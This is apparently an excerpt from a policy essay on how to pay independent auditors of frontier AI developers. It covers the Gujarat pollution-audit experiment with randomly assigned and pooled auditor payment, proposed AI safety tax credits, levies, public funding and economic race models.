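
A group of developers could do the same thing together. For example, five companies facing similar lawsuits over their chatbots' effects on users could pay equal shares into a research institute and put their lawyers on the committee that approves its projects. The institute could hire good psychologists and computer scientists who publish honest papers. But if the committee approved studies of lonely users' other problems and kept turning down studies of what the chatbots told them, the institute's work as a whole would mislead the public even if every published result were true.

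The five developers would pass the ownership and payer-count tests. Some of the projects might not qualify because they are social science, but the same projects would also be ineligible at an independent institute. The closest American precedent for stopping such a body is the order to dissolve the tobacco council, which came more than four decades after the tobacco companies founded it.

A tax rule could keep a payer's executives and lawyers off the committee that chooses projects, and require the institute to publish the proposals it rejected, with the reasons. But payers could still influence a committee that relied on them for next year's budget. Removing that influence would require taking the choice of evaluator, or the decision to renew, away from the company being evaluated, as researchers did with pollution auditors in Gujarat.

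## The Gujarat audit experiment on who chooses and pays the auditor

Since 1996 the Indian state of Gujarat has required many of its most polluting factories to submit a yearly environmental audit. Under the original system, each plant chose and paid a private audit firm. The auditors visited three times a year to measure air and water pollution, then reported to the plant and the state's pollution regulator.

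Regulators, auditors and plants all considered the audit reports unreliable despite the system's safeguards, according to *Truth-Telling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues, 2013). The regulator recertified audit teams every two years and could strike off any that filed false reports, and no firm could audit the same plant for more than three years in a row. But plants paid an average of about 24,000 rupees ($480 at the time) for an audit, while a proper audit of a typical textile plant cost roughly 40,000 rupees, so auditors were probably making up some of the readings.

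### The experiment

In 2009 and 2010, the researchers and the regulator tested a different system on the 473 plants that needed this kind of audit around Gujarat's two largest cities. A random draw put 233 plants under the new system and left 240 under the old one. The new system made four changes:

- The researchers assigned each plant an auditor at random, and the plant had to use it.
- A central pool, which the researchers had raised for the study, paid the auditor a flat 45,000 rupees.
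- Engineering colleges made unannounced visits to repeat a random 20 percent of the auditors' readings, usually within a couple of weeks.
- In the second year, auditors' pay depended on how closely their readings matched the colleges'. The least accurate quarter of auditors earned 35,000 rupees per audit, the next quarter 40,000 and the most accurate half 52,500, which kept the average at 45,000.

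Near the end of the second year, the colleges also took readings at a sample of plants under the old system so the researchers could compare the two systems.

| | Old system | New system |
|---|---|---|
| Auditors' readings of airborne particles just below the legal limit | 73% | 39% |
| Colleges' readings of airborne particles in the same range | 19% | 14% |
| Readings of all pollutants that auditors falsely reported as within the limit | 29% | about 5% |

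"Just below" means between 75 and 100 percent of the limit, a range that lets a plant pass without its readings looking suspiciously low. Under the old system, auditors reported that 7 percent of plants exceeded the limit for particles, while the colleges found that 59 percent did. The new system cut false reports of compliance by about 80 percent.

Some audit firms worked under both systems at once, including 15 of the 34 active in the second year. The same firm was 18 percentage points less likely to report a reading as within the limit under the new system than under the old one, so the improvement didn't come simply from hiring more honest firms.

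About six months after the last audits, pollution at the plants under the new system was 0.21 standard deviations (a measure of how widely the readings vary) lower than at plants under the old system. This result is less secure than the one on false reports, because a few extremely dirty plants under the old system account for much of it. When the researchers capped the highest 1 percent of readings, the difference fell to 0.11. The share of readings within the limit barely changed.

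The dirtiest plants made nearly all the reductions, probably because an accurate report was most likely to get them punished. When a plant polluted more than ten times the limit, the regulator usually threatened to close it or had its power cut off, but it rarely did either to plants only slightly over the limit. Better AI evaluations would inform the public, but they might not make models safer unless a bad result had consequences for the developer.

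### Which change mattered

The experiment can't show how much each change contributed, because every plant under the new system got the same package. The researchers had too few plants to test each part separately, and they doubted that some parts would work alone. Plants that still chose their auditors could shop for a lenient one, even if auditors were paid from a common pool. A randomly assigned auditor might still skip the work if the fee didn't cover the cost of measuring pollution. Without rechecks, an auditor might keep a higher fee as extra profit or share it with the plant.

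Some separate evidence supports pay based on accuracy. At the start of the second year, when this pay began, reported pollution rose by about 0.26 standard deviations at plants under the new system relative to the others. But the researchers didn't randomly assign auditors to the new pay, so something else that changed that year could have contributed. Tentative evidence also suggests that auditors became more accurate at plants under the old system after a college rechecked one of their clients there.

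A tax credit that copied only the pooled payment would probably copy the least effective part of the experiment. The tobacco companies also pooled their money, but their lawyers still chose which projects to fund.

Gujarat adopted the main changes statewide on January 23, 2015, according to 3ie, an organisation that supports evaluations of development programmes. According to *Strengthening third-party audits to reduce pollution*, a summary from J-PAL, the research network behind the experiment, software assigns auditors at random, so neither officials nor auditors can choose, and plants pay a fixed fee. The summary doesn't mention rechecks or pay for accuracy in the statewide system. If the state left them out, the experiment's results may overstate how well the current system works.

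India's Ministry of Environment, Forest and Climate Change (2025) has since issued national rules that also require random assignment. However, they let auditors do work that a project's owner assigns to them, and an owner might try to use this provision to pick its own auditor. The rules leave audit fees to later guidelines.

### Who would choose and pay AI auditors

*Frontier AI Auditing*, a paper led by the AI Verification and Evaluation Research Institute, is the best-known recent proposal for auditing AI developers. In it, Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues (2026) treat payment as an unsolved problem. They want to ban fees that depend on the findings, but consider this insufficient because an auditor may still fear losing future work or access to models. They call for progress by the end of 2026 on other ways to pay auditors, and list insurers, regulator-run funds, business customers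 and an industry-wide levy as possible sources of money. They think payment by insurers or regulators deserves particular attention but don't recommend any one arrangement. The Gujarat experiment is one of the few pieces of evidence they cite.

New American laws and bills mostly let the developer choose its auditor. An Illinois law will require large developers to hire an independent auditor every year, starting in January 2028 at the earliest, according to Skadden's *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* (2026). The developer can pay the auditor but can't make payment depend on the results, and neither can have a financial interest in the other, as Latham & Watkins' *Illinois Joins Growing State Level Effort to Regulate Frontier AI* explains. These protections are useful, but the auditor still depends on the developer for next year's contract.

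Other proposals would have governments license private verifiers. The FRONTIER Act, a bill introduced in the House of Representatives in July 2026, would require the largest developers to hire them, and Connecticut has created a pilot with up to five. *Don't Let AI Developers Hire Their Own Referees*, from the Institute for Law and AI, points out that developers would typically still choose and pay their verifiers under such schemes. *Independent Verification Goes Mainstream*, from Fathom, a nonprofit that promotes licensed verifiers, criticises OpenAI's rival proposal for letting developers retain their own auditors without a licensing system. Licensing could exclude incompetent evaluators, but Gujarat's auditors were certified by the government and still underreported pollution when the plants chose and paid them.

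The Institute for Law and AI would instead require developers to buy liability insurance. An insurer that underestimated the risk would lose its own money, so it would have a strong reason to want an honest evaluation. That incentive is weaker for a disaster that would cost far more than the policy covers. Lawmakers would also have to stop developers from buying the policy from an insurer they owned.

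### A tax credit for payments into a pool

A tax credit could follow Gujarat's example by covering only payments into a pool that assigns evaluators, pays them fixed fees and rechecks some of their work. The developer would pay before it knew who would evaluate its models, and would have no say in the fee or in whether the evaluator got more work. Its $10 million might pay for:

| Use of the money | Amount |
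|---|---|
| Five evaluations, at an average fee of $1.5m | $7.5m |
| A second evaluator to repeat one of the five, chosen at random | $1.5m |
| Running the pool | $1m |
| Total | $10m |

The pool could pay evaluators for accuracy without raising its average payment above $1.5 million per evaluation. If it used Gujarat's proportions, the least accurate quarter of its evaluators would earn $1.17 million per evaluation, the next quarter $1.33 million and the most accurate half $1.75 million.

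Present law would slightly discourage the developer from using this pool. If the IRS treated the pool like the electric utilities' research bodies, 65 percent of the $9 million spent on evaluations and rechecks could count toward the credit, provided the work met the usual conditions for contract research. The first-year credit would then be $0.819 million, compared with $0.91 million if the developer hired an evaluator itself. A flat 20 percent credit on the whole payment would be worth $2 million, which is $1.09 million more in the first year than the credit for hiring an evaluator directly, so the government would in effect be paying the developer that difference to give up its choice of evaluator.

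A developer that expected a damaging report might turn that offer down. It could also join the pool, get a bad report and stop paying the following year. In Gujarat, by contrast, the regulator could close a plant that didn't submit an audit, although about 30 percent of plants still failed to submit one each year. Congress could reduce the problem by requiring developers to commit to the pool for three years and repay their credits if they left early. This would protect the evaluators' income but wouldn't bring in a developer that refused to join.

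The Illinois law could help by making audits compulsory, so that the credit only had to persuade developers to accept an auditor from the pool. The credit would then add little to spending on audits, because developers would have to buy one anyway, so its justification would have to be the auditor's greater independence. It would also have to cover compliance audits expressly, since they may not count as qualified research.

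### Whether a pool could work for frontier models

#### Too few evaluators

Gujarat had 42 audit firms in the first year of the experiment, whereas only a handful of organisations can assess the most advanced AI models. Brundage and colleagues estimated in January 2026 that these organisations employed only a few hundred people specifically for this work. CPA Practice Advisor's *Illinois Ordered an Audit of AI Developers. Who Will Do It?* notes that Illinois has no licence or disciplinary board for AI auditors. Randomly assigning an auditor from a pool of firms that mostly lacked the necessary skills would be worse than letting the developer choose a good one.

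The pool could choose by expertise first and use a random draw only when several evaluators are qualified. *Who Should Run Advanced AI Evaluations* (2024) suggests a similar pool that appoints audit firms according to their expertise. If only one organisation can test for a particular biological risk, the pool could appoint it directly, and the developer would still not be choosing its own evaluator.

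Steady fees might also attract new evaluators. In both years of the Gujarat experiment, more auditors wanted to take part than the researchers needed. But METR might refuse the pool's money because it comes from AI companies, so the pool could lose one of the best evaluators unless METR agreed to take part unpaid.

#### Long relationships and secure access

An evaluator may need months to learn how a developer trains and monitors its models. Changing evaluators every year would waste much of this effort and expose the developer's secrets to more people.

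Duflo and colleagues anticipated part of this problem. They suggest assignments longer than one year in complex fields where an auditor must spend heavily to learn about a client. An AI pool could assign an evaluator for three years and prevent the developer from ending the assignment because of a bad report.

The developer would still need a way to object on security grounds, but an unlimited right to object would let it choose its own evaluator again. If three evaluators were qualified, the developer could get the one it wanted by vetoing the other two. The pool's manager should therefore decide whether an objection is justified. The developer could also retaliate by giving the evaluator slow or incomplete access, so it should lose the credit if it withheld access it had agreed to provide.

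#### No agreed standard for rechecks

The engineering colleges could measure the same pollutant at the same place with the same methods as the auditors. AI evaluators have no comparable standard. Brundage and colleagues say that no generally accepted and sufficiently detailed criteria exist for auditing frontier AI, and *Show Your Work*, from the NYU Stern Center for Business and Human Rights, calls for better audit methods and terms of engagement. Two competent evaluators might get different results because one gave the model better instructions or more computing time.

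The pool could still have a second team recheck the parts of an evaluation that can be repeated. If the developer kept an unchanged copy of the model, the second team could rerun a sample of the tests, inspect the records and see whether the first team had left out bad results. This would catch invented or selectively reported data, which was the main problem in Gujarat, but it wouldn't settle whether a model was safe enough to release. Pay for accuracy should therefore depend only on the repeatable parts. Otherwise, evaluators might report the conclusion they expected the second team to reach instead of their own.

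Another method is to give evaluators a model with a planted flaw and see whether they report it. Duflo and colleagues cite a theoretical proposal for this kind of monitoring, but didn't need it because pollution already varied enough. It could work well for AI if evaluators couldn't tell which model had the flaw and the flaw resembled those in real models.

#### A trusted manager

Random assignment settles which evaluator each developer gets, but whoever runs the pool still has to decide which evaluators qualify, what they test and how much they earn. If the developers' own industry body ran it, that body could favour lenient evaluators without interfering in the random draw. A government agency could face political pressure to protect the industry.

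India's national rules may face a similar problem. Law and Other Things' *The Environment Audit Rules, 2025* argues that gaps in transparency and in the allocation of authority could undermine auditors' credibility. Duflo and colleagues also warn that their results could weaken over time if the people doing the rechecks began to collude with the auditors.

Brundage and colleagues propose a nonprofit to supervise AI auditors, similar to the body that oversees the auditors of American public companies. It would set standards, subject to government approval, and could revoke auditors' accreditation. It could also run the pool, but it would then judge evaluators it had selected. A separate organisation should probably choose and pay for the rechecks, just as the Gujarat experiment used engineering colleges that didn't compete for the same audits.

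## Proposals for an AI safety credit and the case for including outside payments

Two proposals, one from an advocacy group and one from two law professors, would create a tax credit specifically for AI safety. Congress didn't have AI safety in mind when it wrote the existing research credits. Both proposals aim to make developers spend more on safety relative to making models more capable. Their supporters have written mostly about research that developers do themselves, so the case for including outside payments rests largely on other arguments.

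### A 25 percent credit with a spending floor

Americans for Responsible Innovation's *AI Security Tax Incentive*, a short memo, proposes a credit of 25 percent of what a developer spends on AI security research and responsible development. In March 2025 the group began pressing Republicans to put the credit in that year's tax package, as Axios reported. To qualify, a developer would have to:

- spend more in the eligible fields than it did the year before;
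- publish its findings, except for details it withholds for security reasons;
- maintain a public policy on how it manages the risks of its models.

The credit would expire after ten years. The eight eligible fields include governance and fairness as well as technical safety, so the credit might cover legal and social research that does not qualify for the section 41 credit. The requirement for a public policy would exclude few large developers today. Anthropic, Google and OpenAI already had such policies when the group made its proposal. California, New York and Illinois have since enacted laws that cover safety frameworks, according to the American Enterprise Institute's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026).

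The group doesn't specify whether payments to outsiders would count. Haykel's *AI Security Tax Incentives*, the group's longer explanation, stresses that leading developers have the money, the expertise and the best access to advanced models. That suggests the group had in-house research in mind, but neither text rules out paying contractors.

Haykel gives the example of a developer with $1 billion of income and $40 million of eligible spending. Haykel takes 25 percent of the spending, or $10 million, and exempts that much income from tax, but offers this only as one way to apply the credit. At a 21 percent tax rate, the exemption saves the developer $2.1 million, whereas a true credit would save it $10 million, almost five times as much.

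Suppose the developer in the running example spends a steady $40 million a year on its own safety research and then pays an outside evaluator an extra $10 million. If outside payments count, its eligible spending rises to $50 million and it meets the floor:

| | 25 percent of all $50m | 25 percent of the extra $10m |
|---|---|---|
| As a true credit | $12.5m | $2.5m |
| As exempt income | $2.625m | $0.525m |

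If outside payments don't count, the developer gets nothing in any of these cases, because its eligible spending is no higher than last year's.

Haykel's example applies the rate to all eligible spending, so a developer that spent just over the floor would earn a credit on its whole eligible budget. Raising that budget from $40 million to $40.1 million would earn it a credit of about $10 million for an extra $100,000 of research. If it held its budget steady, it would earn nothing.

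Applying the rate only to the increase would avoid the cliff but bring back the flaw in the original 1981 credit. Suppose a developer's safety budget is growing by more than $10 million a year anyway. Spending an extra $10 million this year earns a $2.5 million credit, but it also raises next year's floor by $10 million, which reduces next year's credit by $2.5 million. The developer gains only from having the money a year early, which is worth $0.16 million at the 6.82 percent interest rate used earlier.

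*Tax incentives for AI safety*, a post on the forum LessWrong, suggests a simpler design, in which a company deducts an additional 50 percent of its safety researchers' pay. The deduction would be worth $1.05 million on $10 million of wages. The design has no floor, so it would also reward research the company already does.

Congress passed the 2025 tax act without the safety credit, and no bill to create one seems to have followed. Members have proposed other AI tax credits. One bill in the American Action Forum's *Artificial Intelligence (AI) Policy Tracker* would give employers a credit for 30 percent of what they spend training workers to use AI, up to $2,500 per employee.

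### A credit modelled on orphan drugs

In *Racing to Safety*, Eyal-Cohen and Arbel (2026) estimate that AI developers spend at least ten times, and perhaps hundreds of times, as much on making their systems more powerful as on safety. They think the imbalance persists because developers keep the profits from powerful systems while the public bears the worst risks. They propose a separate credit for safety research, tax incentives for customers who buy secure AI products, and a rule that takes back unsafe developers' tax benefits to pay for public safety work.

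*Catalytic Regulation* (Arbel 2026) models its proposed safety credit on the orphan drug credit. Arbel explains that drug companies already had plenty of money, so the credit changed where they spent the next dollar. Arbel hopes a safety credit would similarly change how research directors assign engineers and chips. The paper's example is OpenAI, which promised its safety team 20 percent of the computing power it had secured but gave it only 1 or 2 percent.

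Arbel writes about encouraging developers' internal safety teams. But the orphan drug credit counts 100 percent of payments to outside testers, so an AI safety credit that copied it would count evaluators' fees in full. The orphan drug credit is weaker evidence that a credit works by itself. Arbel notes that regulators approved hundreds of orphan drugs in the decades after the 1983 act, but the act also gave each drug's maker seven years of exclusive sales, and a safety credit would offer nothing comparable.

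The hardest problem is telling safety research from ordinary product development. Narotzki, a tax scholar who reviewed an earlier draft, explains that under the proposal, the credit would first cover broad kinds of spending that officials can verify, such as alignment research and testing against attacks, and the list would be refined later. Narotzki warns that tax officials may lack the expertise to judge developers' claims.

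Arbel says that the full proposal deals with false claims through attestation and audits, and doubts that developers would devise elaborate schemes to divert a modest subsidy into capability research. But a developer wouldn't need an elaborate scheme, because relabelling $100 million of its existing work as safety research could earn it $25 million from a 25 percent credit without changing what its engineers did.

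Outside payments are somewhat easier to check, because an evaluator that builds no models has less opportunity to pass off capability research as safety work. But a developer could still commission a difficult mathematics benchmark from outsiders, call it a safety project and use it to measure how capable its models had become.

If the credit covered outside evaluations, the rules for taking back tax benefits would also need care. In the draft that Narotzki reviewed, a developer would lose its past benefits if its systems later caused a significant safety failure. If an unfavorable evaluation could have the same result, developers would avoid the evaluators most likely to find problems. It would be safer to require repayment only when a system causes actual harm or a developer hides a known flaw.

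### A higher rate for outside work

Congress could subsidise outside safety work more heavily than a developer's own. No published AI proposal seems to recommend this, but the energy consortium credit favours shared energy research in this way, and France has done the same for payments to public laboratories.

One argument for a higher rate is that outside findings spread further. A developer can keep its staff's safety techniques secret, but a university laboratory that discovers one will probably publish it, and rivals can then use it for free. Arbel uses the term "appropriability problem" for cases where a firm pays for a safety advance and shares it, and its competitors benefit. A developer needs a larger subsidy when it can keep less of the benefit.

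The other argument is that outsiders can contradict the developer. When a company's employees report that its model is safe, readers can't tell whether the company would have let them report the opposite. An outside evaluator with its own reputation and the right to publish gives the public evidence that even an honest in-house team can't.

The argument about spreading knowledge supports subsidising published research, whoever does it. Developers publish some of their own safety work, and Americans for Responsible Innovation would make publication a condition of the credit. A confidential report by an outside evaluator spreads no knowledge. Only the ability to contradict the developer justifies a higher credit rate for outsiders, and an evaluator lacks that ability if the developer controls it or must approve its reports.

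A higher rate for outside work also encourages developers to replace their own safety teams. Suppose outside work earned a flat 25 percent credit while in-house wages stayed under the current research credit. A developer that moved $10 million a year from its own researchers' wages to outside work would lose $0.7 million of credit and gain $2.5 million each year. The government would pay $1.8 million more a year for the same amount of spending.

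The public might also lose something in the exchange. A developer's own safety researchers work beside the people who train the model and can often fix a problem as soon as they find it, whereas an outside evaluator can usually only report it. Six embedded evaluators are valuable partly because the company has its own safety team to act on their findings.

If the spending floor in the Americans for Responsible Innovation proposal covered in-house and outside spending together, a developer that moved $10 million from its own team to an evaluator would show no increase in total spending and earn no credit. But the developer would have to measure in-house safety spending the same way every year, and it could meet the floor by relabelling other work as safety work.

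### The same rate for both

A developer usually knows better than Congress whether its own staff or an outsider should do a job. If both earn the same credit, the developer can choose whichever suits the work. Equal rates also have a considerable advantage over a higher rate for outside work, because they remove the tax reason for one of the easiest abuses, in which a developer moves its safety team into a nonprofit that it controls.

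Equal treatment is hard to design because an outside evaluator's fee includes overhead and in-house wages don't. A $10 million safety project might cost the developer $8.5 million in researchers' wages and $1.5 million in overhead. With a 25 percent credit, the developer would receive $2.125 million for doing the work in-house if only wages counted. For paying an evaluator the same $10 million, it would receive $2.5 million if the whole fee counted and $1.625 million if 65 percent did. The credits would be equal if 85 percent of the fee counted, but a project that spent more on computing would need a different percentage.

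Congress could avoid choosing a percentage by counting what the evaluator spends on researchers, supplies and rented computing. The evaluator would then have to give the developer a breakdown of its costs, which would be easy for a large company but a nuisance for a small nonprofit. Some evaluators also wouldn't want clients to see their profit margins.

A neutral rate also does nothing to make evaluators more independent, because a developer would get the same help whether it used its own staff, a compliant evaluator or a demanding one. Supporters of neutrality can reply that auditing law should deal with independence and that a tax rate is a clumsy way to promote it. That reply is strong where a law already requires independent audits, as in Illinois, but weak where the developer decides whether to have an evaluation at all.

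### Public funding instead of a credit

Any credit lets the developer choose and pay its own evaluator, unless the credit covers only payments to a pool that assigns evaluators. Congress could instead have the government pay evaluators from general taxes or a levy on AI companies. Faivre and Cen (2026), in *Taxing Artificial Intelligence*, come closest to this position. They argue that a tax on the AI sector could give regulators a steady income for the monitoring, auditing and expert staff they need. They don't reject tax credits, but they warn that credits add complexity and invite gaming.

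A levy of only 0.1 percent on $100 billion of annual AI revenue would raise $100 million a year, enough for ten payments of $10 million. Companies could pass some of it on to customers, but at that rate few would notice. *34 Ways to Tax AI* (Ramzanali, 2026) lists taxes on AI revenue and on tokens, the small pieces of text that models process, among other options. Ramzanali also points out that preferential tax policies already help fund the AI boom, which is a reason to hesitate before adding another.

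A levy on revenue would also reach developers with no taxable profit, which an ordinary credit barely helps. Haykel suggests making the safety credit refundable, transferable or tradeable for loss-making developers. The Treasury would pay a refundable credit to the developer in cash, while a developer with a transferable credit of $2.5 million could sell it to a profitable company for perhaps $2.3 million, and the buyer would keep the difference. Both would work, but they would send public money to companies that can raise billions from investors. Paying the evaluator directly would avoid this.

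In August 2026, three House Democrats introduced a bill with a similar levy for a different purpose. It would tax AI developers on tokens or revenue, whichever gave the higher amount, to fund a new agency that creates jobs for people who lose work to AI (Nextgov, *Tech Bills of the Week*, 2026). Faivre and Cen note that taxes can pass the Senate by a simple majority through budget reconciliation, while most other laws need 60 votes to overcome a filibuster. They also warn that Congress may spend the proceeds of such a tax on something else unless the law reserves them for oversight.

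Supporters of credits answer that subsidies are easier to pass than levies. Axios reported in 2025 that Republicans had almost no appetite for new AI regulation, and Arbel makes much the same argument. That was a fair reading of Congress, but states have since been more willing to regulate. The Illinois audit law passed the state House 110 to 0 with support from Anthropic and OpenAI, according to Governing's *Illinois Moves to Become the First State to Mandate AI Safety Audits* (2026).

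Public funding has been modest so far. In June 2026 a House committee advanced a bill to make the federal government's AI testing centre permanent in law and authorise its funding, according to Roll Call's *Federal AI security center measure advanced by House Science* (2026). Another bill in the American Action Forum's tracker would authorise $10 million for the centre in fiscal year 2027, the same amount as the single payment in the running example. In November New York announced a state-backed centre at Binghamton University that will test AI systems and train safety researchers, according to Slashdot's *New York Launches Nation's First State AI Testing Program* (2026).

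Governments also struggle to compete with AI companies for skilled people, as Faivre and Cen acknowledge. A public fund that hired existing evaluators would need fewer new staff than a public laboratory, but it would still need officials who could tell good work from bad. A government that wanted its AI industry to win a race might also not welcome unfavorable findings.

Public money also wouldn't end evaluators' dependence on developers. *California is deciding who may verify AI* (Stan, 2026) reported that METR's inquiry into a hack of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, used about $400,000 of tokens that OpenAI paid for. A public fund could have paid for those tokens, but it couldn't have made OpenAI provide the models or records an evaluator needs. Evaluators would need the developer's consent or a legal right of access to get them.

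### The cost of each extra dollar

A credit is worth its cost to the government only if it leads developers to buy enough additional work. Nobody publishes developers' total spending on outside evaluation and safety research. If it is $200 million a year and all of it earns the current long-run credit of 4.55 percent, the credit comes to $9.1 million. If Congress replaced that with a flat 25 percent credit with no base, a developer's cost for a dollar of outside work would fall from about 95 cents to 75 cents, or by 21 percent.

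In the Congressional Research Service's range of estimates, business research spending rises by roughly 1 to 4 percent for each 1 percent fall in its cost. Applying that range gives:

| | No response | Weak response | Strong response |
|---|---|---|---|
| Developers' outside spending | $200m | $243m | $371m |
| New cost to the government | $41m | $52m | $84m |
| Cost per extra dollar of outside work | – | $1.20 | $0.49 |

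If the government hired the evaluators itself, an extra dollar of work would cost it a dollar, provided developers didn't cut their own payments in response. In this example, the credit is cheaper only if it raises outside spending by more than about 27 percent. Accounting for ordinary deductions changes the dollar amounts but not this break-even point.

The strong response is hard to believe in the short run. Only a few hundred people do this work, so a sudden rise in demand would partly raise fees and salaries. Higher pay would draw more people into the field over several years, but in the meantime developers might spend 21 percent more and get only slightly more evaluation. Some of the extra spending could also come from the budgets of in-house safety teams, which would make the cost per additional dollar of safety work higher than in the table.

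Treating outside and in-house research equally could be the cheapest option or the most expensive, depending on how Congress did it. If Congress counted 100 percent of outside fees in the current research credit, the long-run rate on those fees would rise from 4.55 to 7 percent, costing the government another $4.9 million a year on the existing $200 million. If it instead gave a 25 percent credit to all safety research, in-house work would qualify too. With $1 billion of in-house safety wages now earning 7 percent, that would add $180 million a year even if no one did any more research.

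### What models of AI competition suggest

Economists have modelled how subsidies might affect safety when developers are racing one another. In the model of Jensen, Emery-Xu and Trager (2023), in *Industrial Policy for Advanced AI*, each developer buys computing and divides it between safety (*X*ₛ) and performance (*X*ₚ):

performance = *B* × *X*ₚ^β

safety = *A* × *X*ₛ^α ÷ performance^θ

*A* and *B* measure how productive the developer is at each kind of work, and α and β measure how quickly results grow with computing. θ measures how much harder a system is to make safe as it becomes more powerful. "Safety" means the odds that the developer doesn't cause a disaster. A developer's chance of winning the race is its share of all developers' total performance. The winner collects a prize if no disaster happens, and everyone suffers if one does.

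If a developer doubles its computing for both purposes, its safety changes by a factor of 2^(α − θβ). If α and β are both 0.5, the odds of avoiding a disaster improve by 19 percent when θ is 0.5. They worsen by 16 percent when θ is 1.5, because the harm from the extra performance outweighs the benefit of the extra safety work. Jensen and colleagues find that, when developers are identical, cheaper computing makes the world safer only if θ is less than α ÷ β.

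If developers can relabel capability research as safety work and claim the credit for it, the credit in effect subsidizes both, and in this model such a subsidy can make a disaster more likely. An outside payment that clearly buys only safety work avoids that problem, though a developer could still use the tax savings to race faster.

In the model, a large enough subsidy to a single developer makes disaster very unlikely, because that developer gets so far ahead that it can concentrate on safety. A smaller subsidy can raise the risk by leading competitors to cut corners. A nonrefundable credit could have some of this effect, because it would help profitable developers but not their loss-making rivals. The effect would probably be slight, since evaluation fees are tiny compared with what developers spend on computing.

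In follow-up work, Jensen, Trager and Emery-Xu, in *Roles for third parties in promoting safe AI innovation*, compare three policies:

- a subsidy that developers can spend only on safety research;
- a subsidy on all of a developer's spending if an auditor certifies that its plans will meet a safety target;
- a penalty for developers that miss the target.

All three do better than a general computing subsidy. The certified subsidy and the penalty can be much more effective than the safety-only subsidy, in both safety and cost, because a developer that gets cheaper safety research can still choose to be only slightly safer unless it must reach a target. Developers might even welcome penalties, because each could slow down without worrying that a rival would take advantage.

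A tax credit for evaluation fees is closest to the safety-only subsidy, so these results are evidence, though not strong evidence, against relying on it alone. In the 2023 model, developers know everything about one another, the prize for winning is fixed, and nobody can join or leave the race. The researchers also tested their claims by computer on many combinations of numbers instead of proving them. Most importantly, the certified subsidy works only if an auditor can tell whether a developer will meet the target, and AI evaluators don't yet have an agreed standard for that.

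The benefit of more safety work also depends on what developers give up to do it. Gan (2026), in *Safety Research and the Allocation of Frontier Compute*, models a developer that divides its computing among capability research, safety research and customers. If full-speed development has a 75 percent chance of ending in catastrophe, shifting computing from customers to safety, mostly early on, reduces the chance to 51 percent. If the chance starts at 25 percent, it falls to 14 percent. These figures depend on assumptions that nobody can yet check. In Gan's model, a regulator controls where the extra computing comes from. Under a tax credit, the developer would decide what to cut, and it could pay for outside evaluation by shrinking its own safety team.

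### Paying for certified results

Arbel proposes rewarding results by giving businesses and individuals a tax credit, perhaps 10 percent, for using AI services that meet certified safety standards. Foreign developers would also have a reason to meet the standards, just as foreign manufacturers redesigned appliances to qualify for American energy-efficiency incentives. A developer with no taxable profit would still benefit, because its customers would claim the credit.

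Subsidising certified AI services would cost far more than subsidising evaluation. A 10 percent credit on $10 billion of certified services would cost the government $1 billion a year, much of it for services that customers would have bought anyway. It would also put certifiers under heavy pressure. A developer that lost its certificate could lose a 10 percent price advantage on billions of dollars of sales, far more than the certifier's fee, so it would have a strong reason to look for a lenient certifier. According to Stan, California lawmakers passed a bill in 2026 to certify independent verifiers by 2028, but certification alone didn't keep Gujarat's auditors honest.

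Prizes are a cheaper way to pay for results. The AI Grand Challenges Act, a Senate bill listed in the American Action Forum's tracker, would have the National Science Foundation offer prizes of at least $1 million for solving problems that could include AI safety and transparency. A university or nonprofit could win one even if it owed no tax, and no developer would choose the winner. A prize suits a problem with a clear test of success, such as building a tool that detects a hidden flaw planted in a model. It wouldn't pay an evaluator for a four-month review inside a company if the review found no problems.
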